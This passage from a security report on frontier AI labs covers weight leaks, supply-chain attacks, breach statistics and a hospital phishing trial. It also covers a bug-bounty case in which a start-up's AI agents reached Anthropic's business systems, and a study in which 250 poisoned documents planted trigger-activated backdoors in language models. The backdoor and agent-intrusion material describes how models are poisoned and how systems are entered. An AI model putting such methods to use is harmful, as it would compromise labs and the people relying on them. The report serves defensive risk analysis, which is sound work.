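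David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen", because thousands of people probably had access across the 40 organisations. If 1,000 people had access and each was 99.9 percent certain not to share it, the chance that at least one would is about 63 percent. Lindner also concluded that China must already have the model if a random chat group did. That is a guess, though his reasoning is a cause for concern.

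The case casts doubt on labs' claims to have reached RAND's third security level (SL3). *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes frontier companies' security as broadly equivalent to SL3, but the chat group that got in through a supplier was much weaker than the attackers SL3 is meant to stop. However, RAND designed its levels to protect model weights, and nobody has reported that the group came near them.

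One insider case involved tampering at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from an American government research programme on hidden flaws in AI, cites news reports that an intern sabotaged model training by changing code without permission. ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for interfering with a training project but said some reports had exaggerated the damage. Unlike the attackers in most theories of tampering, the intern was junior and had no known sponsor.

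Companies also leak their own secrets without an attacker. On March 31, 2026, Anthropic accidentally published about 513,000 lines of source code for its coding tool Claude Code by leaving a file in a public release. VentureBeat reports that this was the second such mistake in 13 months. Competitors could read the instructions the tool gives its model and see how it coordinates several AI agents. Earlier that month, Anthropic had also revealed the existence of Mythos through a misconfigured publishing system.

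### The record on stolen weights

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts from over 30 countries, reports no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. No company or government appears to have confirmed one between then and early December 2026. This does not rule out thefts that a lab never noticed or chose to keep secret.

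The Meta and Mistral leaks don't contradict this, because both companies had already given the weights to people outside. NovelAI, a small company that sells AI-written stories and images, may be a counterexample. Its owner, Anlatan, asked GitHub to take down copies of its software, complaining of leaked proprietary software and of a user who was distributing "our model and development code". Anlatan didn't explain in the request how the model had leaked. If an intruder took it, closed weights have been stolen, though from a company much smaller than a frontier lab and probably with much weaker defences.

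Fireworks hasn't said whether the thieves took any weights. Some AI hosting companies store models that customers have adapted with their own data, and the phrase "other AI-related data" could cover such models.

Distillation extracts a model's capabilities from its answers, without taking the weights. OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026), an entry in an international record of AI incidents, covers Anthropic's accusation that Chinese companies used large networks of accounts to extract Claude's capabilities this way. The word "theft" could mislead a reader who is counting stolen weights, because the companies would have had only the model's answers.

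The lack of confirmed thefts could have several explanations, and more than one may be true. Labs may be defending weights better than anything else. According to the essay on the security gap, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes limits on outgoing traffic and a rule that lets machines run only approved programs, both of which RAND recommends. Weights may also be less tempting than they look. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year on prominent tests, so a criminal who can wait has no need to steal.

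The temptation to steal model weights has probably grown since the early leaks, and states that saw no reason to do so in 2024 may have one now. In June 2024 Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told *The New York Times* that the company's latest technology would probably not do great harm in someone else's hands. Less than two years later, Anthropic was restricting Mythos to selected partners. Labs also keep versions of their models without safety training for testing, and a thief who took one would have no refusals to remove.

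### Credentials from suppliers, weights from recipients

The five supply-chain incidents in the table gave attackers credentials, contact details, access to a signing process, a vendor's files and a chance to infect customers, but none is known to have given them weights. As far as anyone knows, the two leaks of weights both came from people the developer had sent the files to.

Poisoned packages might still give an attacker a route to model weights. The malware in these attacks was built to collect credentials, which the attackers could readily sell. A worm that publishes 84 malicious versions in six minutes gets noticed, while the SVR's selective operation against SolarWinds' customers stayed hidden for months. A patient attacker with the same foothold on an OpenAI engineer's laptop might have kept quiet and looked for a way to the models. These incidents show what criminals did with this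 access in 2026, but a state might be able to do more with it.

The pattern for weights also rests on only two cases, in which Meta and Mistral had given outsiders downloadable copies of their models. Most frontier labs now let customers query their leading closed models without holding the weights, so the kind of recipient who leaked Llama no longer exists for those models. The people who could leak them are the lab's own staff with direct access and the staff of any company that hosts the models for it. A lab with few such people can learn little about its current risk from two old leaks, except that a recipient needs no sophisticated tools to leak weights.

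### Who told the public

Disclosure bias could explain much of this pattern, since some incidents become public more readily than others. The last column of the table is a rough test of this. Companies announced four of the five supply-chain incidents, and Mercor confirmed its breach after a gang claimed to have the data. No company was first to reveal any of the four incidents involving people with access. Leakers posted weights online in two of them, and the press reported the other two.

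Supply-chain compromises are harder to keep private. A poisoned package is public, so security firms can study it and publish lists of affected products, and an infected lab can expect customers to ask about it. OpenAI also couldn't replace its Mac certificate without telling millions of people to update, and it explained the Axios incident ten days after it happened. The 2023 incident involved no customer data. OpenAI told only its staff, and the public didn't learn of it for 15 months.

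The public record probably overstates the share of supply-chain compromise at AI companies and understates quiet intrusions, stolen logins and employees who take files without posting them. The 2026 package attacks were much more noticeable than the Notepad++ hijacking, and criminals were behind at least two of the three.

The bias is worse for weights, because both leaks became known only when somebody released the weights publicly. A thief who wanted to use or sell them would have kept quiet. Recipients leaked both sets, but this provides almost no information about whether a state has taken weights in secret, or by which route.

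Even prompt company statements need some caution. "No evidence" of a loss may mean that investigators looked carefully and found nothing, or that the logs didn't go back far enough. Microsoft had to correct such a statement about its source code in 2024. News reports can also overstate the number of attacks. VentureBeat described three attacks by adversaries on AI companies within 50 days in the spring of 2026, but one was a flaw in Codex that a security researcher had found and OpenAI had fixed.

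Because labs under-report incidents, the known supply-chain attacks are a minimum. Within six weeks, two untargeted attacks ran code inside OpenAI, which was already tightening its defences after the first when the second happened. A lab can therefore expect poisoned packages to reach its machines even if no state is interested in it. The public record gives no comparable minimum for intrusions and stolen logins, because a lab that loses only its own secrets has little reason to disclose the loss. The public learned of the 2023 break-in because two people talked to a reporter.

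## Breach statistics: how often each route is used and how long it goes unnoticed

Frontier AI labs disclose too few incidents to show how often attackers use each route. Three annual reports cover far more breaches, at organisations ranging from hospitals to factories. They show how common each route is, how long intruders go unnoticed and what victims lose, but few of the victims resemble a frontier lab.

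### How a breach gets counted

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* has the largest sample, with more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries between November 2024 and October 2025. Verizon, an American telecoms company, counts a case as a breach only if someone unauthorised obtained data. It pools records from almost a hundred contributors, including incident-response firms, insurers and law enforcement agencies, along with publicly disclosed cases. For this edition it also collected many more cases in bulk from large extortion and espionage campaigns. Verizon acknowledges that classified breaches are less likely to enter the sample and that ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, may be overrepresented.

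Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations that Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, carried out in 2025. Most victims are in the sample because they called Mandiant in, so it misses companies that dealt with a break-in themselves or never noticed one, and it probably overrepresents serious cases.

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) is based on research by the Ponemon Institute, which interviews staff at organisations that have had a breach. The 2025 edition covered 600 organisations. The research includes only organisations that know about their breach and are willing to discuss it, and the costs are estimates based on their answers.

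### The figures by route

| Measure | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaws | Verizon 31%, Google Cloud 32% | Break-ins that began this way |
| Stolen credentials | Verizon 13%, Google Cloud 9% | Break-ins that began with a stolen login |
| Phishing | Verizon 16%, Google Cloud 11% | Break-ins that began with a deceptive message |
| Third parties | Verizon 48% | Breaches in which a vendor or a flaw in its product played any part |
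| Insiders of all kinds | Verizon 12% | Mistakes as well as deliberate acts |
| Deliberate misuse by insiders | Verizon under 4% | Includes staff who broke rules for convenience |
| Time until discovery | Google Cloud 14 days, IBM 183 days | A median and a mean |
| Cost to the victim | IBM $4.99 million | The average for one breach |

Mandiant's breakdown by route, reported by SecurityWeek, also includes 10 percent for "prior compromise", where one intruder takes over access that another already had. The first intruder could have used any method, so this category doesn't show how access was first gained.

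Verizon found that 13 percent of break-ins began with stolen credentials, down from 22 percent in the previous edition of its report. Part of the fall is because Verizon now counts pretexting separately, at 6 percent. In pretexting, the attacker cons the victim in conversation, for example by posing as the IT help desk. Under the old method, stolen credentials would have been at 16 percent. Some phishing and pretexting also yields a login. If all of it did, credential theft would account for 35 percent of break-ins and overtake exploited flaws as the most common route. Attackers also use stolen logins later in a break-in, and Verizon found credential abuse at some stage in 39 percent of cases.

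Stolen logins are common partly because they are cheap. Criminals who sell access to company networks typically ask about $700 for an ordinary account and $1,300 for an administrator's, according to Verizon. Brokers offer far more for a flaw in a firewall. Access to a frontier lab would presumably cost more than access to an average company.

The 48 percent for third parties is a much broader measure than supply-chain compromise. Verizon counts any breach that involves a flaw or backdoor in a vendor's product, theft of data a vendor was storing, or a break-in through a vendor's connection to the victim. A breach through an unpatched firewall therefore counts toward both this figure and the 31 percent for exploited flaws, although it is ordinary direct intrusion.

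The 31 percent leaves out breaches caused by errors or misuse, so exploited flaws make up roughly 27 percent of all breaches. If all those flaws were in bought software, only about 21 of the 48 points would remain for everything else. Those 21 points still include credential theft, where thieves logged in to a vendor's service with a customer's stolen password, so tampered products like SolarWinds' Orion must make up an even smaller share.

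Insiders are at least as hard to count. Verizon's 12 percent consists largely of accidents, such as sending files to the wrong person. Verizon classed 766 breaches as deliberate misuse of access, but the motive in 60 percent of them was convenience, as when an employee emails company files home to keep working. The motive was money in 33 percent and espionage in 4 percent. If those shares hold for all 766 cases, about 30 of the year's 22,000 breaches involved an insider spying for a government or a competitor. Insiders look far more important in trade-secret lawsuits, where most of the accused are employees or business partners.

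Thirty is probably too low, because an insider who copies files as part of their normal work is among the hardest intruders to notice. Verizon's definition of a breach also excludes some placed insiders, such as North Korean remote workers who only collect a salary, however much they could have taken. Verizon estimates that these workers used about 15,000 stolen identities, typically three to five each, which suggests a few thousand people.

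Verizon also cites data from NetClean, which sells software for detecting illegal material on work computers. Across almost 270,000 machines, NetClean found that about one employee in 500 had opened extremist, violent or exploitative material that could expose them to blackmail. At that rate, a lab with 1,000 staff would employ two such people. Lab employees may differ from the average, and few people with such a secret will ever be blackmailed.

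### Time until discovery, and cost

Mandiant's median dwell time rose from 11 days to 14 in a year. Organisations in IBM's sample took an average of 183 days to notice a breach and another 64 to contain it, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*. Much of the gap between these figures could come from comparing a median with a mean. If victims discovered nine intrusions after 14 days each and a tenth after 1,700, the median would be 14 days and the mean 183. Ransomware gangs also shorten the typical dwell time by announcing themselves when they demand payment, and Verizon found ransomware in 48 percent of breaches.

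For a lab worried about state-backed intruders, the more relevant figure is Mandiant's median of 122 days before detection, which applies to both espionage and North Korean IT workers. Mandiant (2026) explains that some intruders go unnoticed for longer by hiding in network-edge devices such as firewalls, which often lack the monitoring that companies install on laptops and servers. The median also excludes intruders who were never caught.

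The reports provide little evidence that supply-chain compromises last much longer than other breaches. Cycode, which sells software for securing supply chains, highlights IBM's finding that organisations took 258 days to identify and contain these compromises, tied for the longest of any route. That is only 11 days longer than the 247-day average for all breaches. IBM's category probably contains many ordinary break-ins at vendors, so its figure may be a poor guide to how long a carefully hidden backdoor would last.

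Criminals who break in often pass their access to another group, and SecurityWeek reports that the median time before this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Mandiant thinks many first intruders now install the second group's malware automatically. A lab hit by an untargeted attack may therefore have almost no time to cancel stolen credentials before the second group has them.

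Average breach costs differ little between the routes. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) found that malicious insider attacks had the highest average cost, at $4.92 million. Supply-chain compromise came next at $4.91 million, according to Security Management's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop*. The $10,000 gap is too small to be meaningful in a sample of 600 organisations spread across many routes.

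IBM's averages also measure the victim's losses, such as investigation costs and lost business, rather than the attacker's gain. The 2026 average is about a sixteenth of RAND's estimate of the cost of training GPT-4. A lab that based its security budget on IBM's average would spend far too little on protecting its weights.

### What the publishers sell

All three publishers sell security services. IBM reports that organisations that use AI and automation extensively in their security save $1.93 million per breach, and it sells such tools. Companies that buy them may also be better run in other ways, so the tools may not account for all of the savings. Verizon suggests that companies with outdated mobile modems consider private mobile networks, which it sells.

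The publishers sometimes report findings that go against their commercial interests. eSecurity Planet's *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* notes IBM's finding that victims' own staff identified and contained breaches about 15 percent faster than outside providers, though IBM is one of those providers. The publishers' commercial interests seem more likely to lead them to exaggerate the overall danger than to favour one route.

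### From a share of breaches to a lab's risk

In an appendix to Verizon's report, the risk specialist Tony Martin-Vegue warns readers not to treat a share of breaches as a probability. Ransomware appeared in 48 percent of breaches, but this doesn't mean a company has a 48 percent chance of a ransomware attack. The figure describes only organisations that had already been breached, and a lab's defences may fail in different places.

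Suppose attackers use the four routes at ordinary companies in the proportions below, and a lab stops a certain share of the attacks that would have succeeded elsewhere. All the inputs are invented.

| Route | Breaches at ordinary companies | Share the lab stops | Breaches that remain | Share of the lab's remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credential theft | 45 | 99% | 0.45 | 5% |
| Direct intrusion | 40 | 95% | 2 | 24% |
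| Insider | 10 | 80% | 2 | 24% |
| Supply-chain compromise | 5 | 20% | 4 | 47% |

The lab has cut its total risk from 100 breaches to 8.45. Supply-chain compromise causes 5 percent of breaches at other companies but almost half of the lab's remaining ones. It is now the most likely route for a breach at the lab, even though the lab is slightly safer against it than other companies are.

Verizon's repair figures suggest that a lab could gain most on the common routes. After detection, the median organisation took 43 days to completely fix even flaws that the US government lists as known to be exploited. A lab that met RAND's SL3 would fix them within a week. A lab has less control over its suppliers. Among the vendors whose cloud accounts Verizon's contributors examined, only 23 percent had fixed all their problems with multifactor authentication. Vendors took almost eight months to fix half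 of their weak passwords and excessive permissions.

The example assumes that attackers try the four routes at the lab in the same proportions as elsewhere. Criminals who attack whoever is vulnerable might, but a state targeting this particular lab would look for the weakest defence and concentrate on it. Supply-chain compromise could then account for more than 47 percent of the lab's risk.

### Ordinary attacks, trends and state operations

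The statistics best describe the ordinary attacks that every lab faces, whether or not a state is interested in it. Exploiting software flaws has been the most common way for attackers to get in among Mandiant's cases for six years running, and it now also leads in Verizon's much broader sample. A lab that hasn't dealt with unpatched software and stolen logins is exposed to a very large number of criminals, and has little reason to worry first about a backdoor like SUNBURST.

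Trends over several years are useful if the counting method stays the same. Exploited flaws rose from 20 to 31 percent of Verizon's cases in one year. Third-party involvement doubled from 15 to 30 percent in the 2025 edition, according to Security Management's *Third-Party Involvement in Confirmed Security Breaches Doubled* (2025), and reached 48 percent in 2026. Part of each increase may come from cases that Verizon began collecting in bulk. A single campaign can add many victims at once, as when a criminal group exploited a flaw in Oracle's business software at more than 100 organisations.

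The share of breaches in Verizon's sample that involved insiders of all kinds fell from 18 percent to 12 percent, but the number rose from about 2,200 to about 2,700 because the sample grew from 12,195 breaches to more than 22,000.

The latest figures already lag behind the technology, because Verizon's cases end in October 2025, months before Mythos built its exploits and before the package attacks of spring 2026. Verizon and Anthropic also studied 793 people or groups whom Anthropic had penalised for using its models in cyberattacks between March 2025 and February 2026. Most had asked for help with well-known techniques, and less than 2.5 percent of the techniques were rare. AI was then mainly making familiar attacks quicker, which should increase the number of ordinary attacks on a lab. Attacks on AI systems have also become more common. In 2025, 13 percent of the organisations in IBM's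 sample reported a breach involving their AI models or applications, most often through compromised apps or plug-ins. By 2026 the figure was more than 20 percent, according to IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026). These were mostly businesses that use AI, so the figures are weak evidence about attacks on the companies that train it.

State operations appear unevenly in the statistics. Espionage was a motive in 16 percent of the information-sector breaches in Verizon's data and 5 percent of those in professional services. A frontier lab could reasonably be placed in either sector, so its apparent risk depends on the classification. About a quarter of the espionage incidents involved social engineering. State hackers often spend a long time gaining a target's trust, for example by posing as recruiters, and some then persuade the target to open a code project that contains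 malware.

These statistics don't give the chance that a state's quiet operation would succeed, because the reports count successful attacks and not attempts. Suppose that, of 100 breaches, 16 began with phishing and 5 with a tampered product. If attackers had sent 160,000 phishing messages and tried to corrupt ten products, each message would have had a 0.01 percent chance of working and each supply-chain operation a 50 percent chance. If they had instead tried to corrupt 5,000 products, the chance for each supply-chain operation would have been 0.1 percent, but the published shares would be the same.

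## Controlled tests of each route

Researchers who stage an attack can count the failed attempts that breach statistics leave out, and they don't have to reconstruct what the attacker did from surviving logs. But they need the target's permission or a harmless payload (the code that an attack delivers), and most stop once they have shown that a way in exists.

### Lookalike packages at more than 35 companies

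In 2021 the security researcher Alex Birsan got his own code to run inside more than 35 large companies, including Apple, Microsoft, PayPal, Netflix, Tesla and Uber, according to MacRumors' *Researcher breaches systems of over 35 companies* (2021). Companies often write packages for their own use and keep them in a private library. Birsan uploaded packages with the same names to the public libraries for Python, JavaScript and Ruby, and the companies' automated systems installed his versions instead of the real ones. He didn't have to deceive any employee. He called the weakness "dependency confusion" because the packages a program needs to run are known as its dependencies.

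Naked Security's *How one man silently infiltrated dozens of high-tech networks* (2021) stresses that Birsan's test was research, not a real attack, and that he had help. Willison (2021) reports that companies paid him more than $130,000 in bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws. That is roughly $3,700 for each company he entered, far less than brokers offer for a firewall flaw, though a bounty isn't a market price. The test shows that one skilled person with some help could reach dozens of large companies without a state's budget.

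Birsan's 35 successes don't give a success rate, because the number of companies Birsan tried is missing. They also can't confirm or refute RAND's 2024 estimate that a lone professional has a 20 to 40 percent chance of making useful progress through third-party code. RAND's experts didn't count running code on a random company machine as progress, and Birsan had no reason to go further.

Birsan also did not need to compromise a supplier, because the companies' own tools chose the wrong package. His test is therefore weak evidence about harder operations such as altering Orion's build process. His method was stealthier than the SVR's in one respect, because a package that copies one company's internal name has almost no other users who might report it. Requiring new packages to reach a minimum age before installation would probably have kept out the TanStack and LiteLLM malware, but it therefore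 gives much less protection here.

No single update could fix the weakness, because a public library has no list of the names that companies use in private and so can't refuse packages that copy them. CNCF's *Repojacking exposed private repositories through supply-chain compromise*, an entry in the open-source foundation's catalogue of supply-chain attacks, reports that organisations made the repairs themselves, one code repository or one build at a time. Most package tools already had a safer setting, though CNCF was unsure whether all of them did. It classed the cause as closest to negligence, since somebody had configured a tool badly. Packagist, the company behind PHP's main public library, responded with *Preventing Dependency Confusion in PHP with Composer*, which explains the problem to PHP developers.

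A lab therefore has to get this setting right on every system that builds its software, and a new team can bring the weakness back by misconfiguring a new one. Five years later, the poisoned Axios package ran on OpenAI's systems, and OpenAI blamed a similar misconfiguration.

### Eight months of phishing at a hospital system

The largest of these tests covered 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital system that sent its staff one fake phishing message in each of eight months in 2023. Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed the results in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*. The hospital system had randomly assigned the employees to five groups. Four groups each saw a different kind of training page when they clicked on a link in one of the messages, and the fifth saw only an error message. Employees received the messages in different orders, so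 that an easy one in a particular month wouldn't look like progress.

In the first month, 9.7 percent of staff clicked. By the eighth month, 56 percent had clicked at least once and 26 percent at least twice. Avoiding the early messages poorly predicted avoiding the later ones.

Training made very little difference. The trained groups' failure rate averaged 1.7 percentage points lower than the untrained group's. The hospital's separate annual security course had no measurable effect, even on people who had taken it in the previous month. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed fewer than a quarter of them. People who finished the interactive training were 19 percent less likely to click on a later message, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues cite an earlier 15-month study of 14,000 corporate employees, which found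 no benefit from this sort of training and some evidence of harm.

The wording of the message mattered far more. A warning about an Outlook password fooled 1.8 percent of recipients, while a notice about vacation policy fooled 30.8 percent. An attacker who can easily write and try many messages is therefore more likely to find one that works, and AI models make writing them easy. The hospital took its messages from a commercial training product, so the trial didn't compare AI-written messages with human-written ones.

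An attacker usually needs only one employee to make a mistake. If a lab has 50 people who work directly with model weights, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of clicking, about the rate for a typical message in the trial, the chance that at least one clicks is 99.5 percent. If training cuts each person's chance to 8.3 percent, the chance that at least one clicks is still 98.7 percent. With the weakest message, which fooled 1.8 percent, it would be about 60 percent. Engineers may be warier than hospital staff, but they would have to be much warier to change the conclusion.

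The trial counted a failure as soon as someone opened the link, before they had typed a password, so it didn't measure how many logins would have been stolen. A hardware security key would also protect many people who did type their password. The hospital had set its email system to let the fake messages through, but in two of the months it got this setting wrong for one group of staff, and the system quarantined nearly all the fake messages sent to them. This suggests that an ordinary filter would have stopped most of the messages, although a filter may recognise a training company's messages more easily than a new message from a state.

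The trial may also understate what a patient attacker can do, because each employee got one generic message a month, without the slow trust-building that state hackers use.

### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026 Cathedral reported that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. Four former staff of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency had founded the security start-up months earlier. Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which lets outsiders test the company's systems. *The Washington Post* reviewed a draft of Cathedral's report, and 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026) summarises the newspaper's findings in detail.

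The agents exploited flaws in commercial software that Anthropic and other companies use for administration and sales. They reached meeting records, details of salaries and job offers, and Slack conversations about advanced AI models. Chowdhary (2026) points out in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that neither side has named the vendors or the flaws.

Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered limited parts of its sales, human resources and IT systems, which held some business contacts and basic records of user accounts. It said the researchers had not reached customers' messages to Claude, Claude's replies, the code of its AI systems or any model weights. It said Cathedral had first spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. The two accounts of the timing agree if Cathedral measured its time from when the agents turned to the business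 software.

Those failed days suggest that Anthropic's own software was harder to break than the products it had bought. Testers seldom publicise their failures, and this one became public because Anthropic had a reason to mention it. A reader who knew only the 12-hour figure would overestimate how easily such agents can get in by any route.

Cathedral and Anthropic disagree about how serious the entry was. In its draft, Cathedral described a severe mismatch between what attackers can now do and the defences around America's most important technology. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the national security implications, had not fully followed the programme's rules and had not truthfully reported everything it did inside the systems. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to an absolute minimum.

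Both companies have interests at stake. Cathedral sells AI security tools, and at least three federal agencies had recently hired it. People familiar with the test told the newspaper that Cathedral wanted to draw attention to security problems at leading AI developers. An unnamed Trump administration official was alarmed that "a bunch of kids" had managed this and thought China might not be far behind, but earlier in the year the administration had put Anthropic on a list of suppliers barred from federal systems. Anthropic would naturally prefer customers to think the entry was minor.

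Alex Stamos, the security chief of Cognition, which makes AI coding tools, reviewed the draft at the newspaper's request and thought the researchers had found a significant problem. According to Europa Press' *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic* (2026), he said that connecting outside applications to company systems is already an enormous problem for everyone, and that Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic the month before, had also criticised it for relying on ordinary commercial software, and said this kind of technology shouldn't start in a private company's Slack channels.

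The "business systems" that Cathedral reached could matter more than the phrase suggests, because Slack conversations about advanced models, like the OpenAI staff forum that a hacker copied from in 2023, may hold algorithmic insights. The test is much weaker evidence about the security of the weights. The agents didn't reach them, but that doesn't show that they couldn't have, because Cathedral's access ended within a day and bug bounty rules discourage testers from pushing further.

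The test also falls between direct intrusion and supply-chain compromise. The agents exploited software flaws, but in other companies' products, which Anthropic had trusted with its data. Nobody tampered with those products, unlike in the SolarWinds case. Public accounts don't establish whether the software ran on Anthropic's machines or the vendors'. If it ran on Anthropic's, the test was much like breaking in through a flawed firewall. If it ran on the vendors', it was closer to a supply-chain compromise, because the agents entered through a supplier's connection to the lab. Verizon would count such a breach under both exploited flaws and third parties. The double count makes sense for defenders, because faster patching and stricter limits on what outside applications can read would both have helped.

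State hackers already have tools like these. Chowdhary notes that in November 2025 Anthropic said Chinese state hackers had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations.

### 250 poisoned documents

Researchers can test tampering by training their own models on deliberately corrupted data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They tested whether an attacker must corrupt a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison, or only a fixed number of documents.

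Researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data at random. Each contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the 13-billion-parameter models' training text.

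Two further experiments gave similar results. In one, the trigger made a partly trained model of 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German, and the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the training data. In the other, the researchers poisoned fine-tuning, the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to obey harmful requests when the trigger was present and to refuse them otherwise. For the Llama model, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack.

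These are among the best-controlled results for any route, but they are a long way from secretly altering a frontier model. The behaviours tested were simple. Souly and colleagues say future work should test more complex ones, such as an AI agent taking harmful actions in particular situations, and check whether these need more documents. The secret loyalty that Banerjee and Aarne fear is more complex still.

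The researchers also didn't test whether backdoors planted early in training would survive the extensive further training that a lab gives its models before release. Earlier work that they cite is inconclusive. One study found that gibberish backdoors survived two kinds of further training, but in models of at most 7 billion parameters. Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" experiment found that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, but its researchers hadn't planted them in the first stage of training. In the German experiment, more training on clean text slowly wore the backdoor away.

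The researchers also put the documents straight into the training data, whereas a real outsider could only publish them and hope that the lab used them. This gap is large for public data, although the team cites an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's text. Fine-tuning data, by contrast, often comes from outside contractors. Souly and colleagues note that adversaries might infiltrate those contractors, but that few people have studied how feasible this is. The researchers assumed this access, though getting it may be the hardest part of planting a useful backdoor.

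The experiment also didn't include a defender searching for the backdoor without already knowing the trigger, so it can't show how long the backdoor would have stayed secret at a lab that was looking for one. After fine-tuning, the poisoned models behaved normally without the trigger and scored about as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks, so a lab's routine performance tests would probably have missed the change.

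### Staying hidden after the first step

Birsan's packages, the hospital's messages and Cathedral's agents all tested the first step of an attack. An attacker who wants to steal weights or keep reading a lab's messages has to stay inside unnoticed, perhaps for months, and a good chance of getting in doesn't guarantee that.

As a hypothetical example, suppose an attacker's first step works 90 percent of the time, and defenders then have a 10 percent chance of noticing each week. An attacker who gets in has a 28 percent chance of staying hidden for 12 weeks, so the chance of doing both is about 25 percent. If the weekly chance of detection were 2 percent instead, the chance of doing both would be 71 percent. A test that stopped once the attacker got in would show a 90 percent success rate in both cases.

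Cathedral's test is the only one of the three in which the target's defenders tried to catch the intruder. Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged "some" of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). This is encouraging, since the SVR spent about seven weeks in Microsoft's email before anyone noticed. But "some" implies that the monitoring missed the rest. Cathedral also planned to report itself, so it had less reason than a spy to work slowly or hide, and agents that find a way in within hours are probably easier to detect than a patient human intruder.

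A lab could give a trusted team a foothold, tell as few of its security staff as possible, and record how many weeks pass before somebody notices. The test would cost more than a bug bounty, and the lab might have reason to keep an embarrassing result private.

### Insiders

None of these experiments tested whether an employee would betray a lab. Clicking on a link about vacation policy is a mistake, and it doesn't show whether someone would sell a model. The cost model's 0.7 chance of recruiting an insider, and the RAND score behind it, therefore rest on expert opinion.

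Testing whether staff could be recruited as insiders would be difficult to do well. Somebody would have to approach them under a false identity and offer them money, which could damage trust whether or not anyone accepted. Employees who suspected a test would refuse and look more loyal than they are. RAND's SL4 calls for occasional integrity tests, but a lab that ran them would have good reasons not to publish the results.

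If a lab approached 100 employees and all of them refused, the true share who would accept could still be as high as 3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, there is about a 78 percent chance that at least one of 50 people with access to the weights would accept. A lab that met SL3 couldn't run a test this large on the people who work directly with the weights, because it would have fewer than 100 of them.

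Detection is easier to test because it doesn't require a disloyal employee. A lab could ask a trusted engineer to copy several hundred harmless, marked files to a personal account over a few months, as Linwei Ding did with real ones, and see whether its monitoring raised an alarm. If Google had run this test in 2021 using a note-taking program to copy the files, it might have learned before Ding began that its software couldn't detect such transfers.
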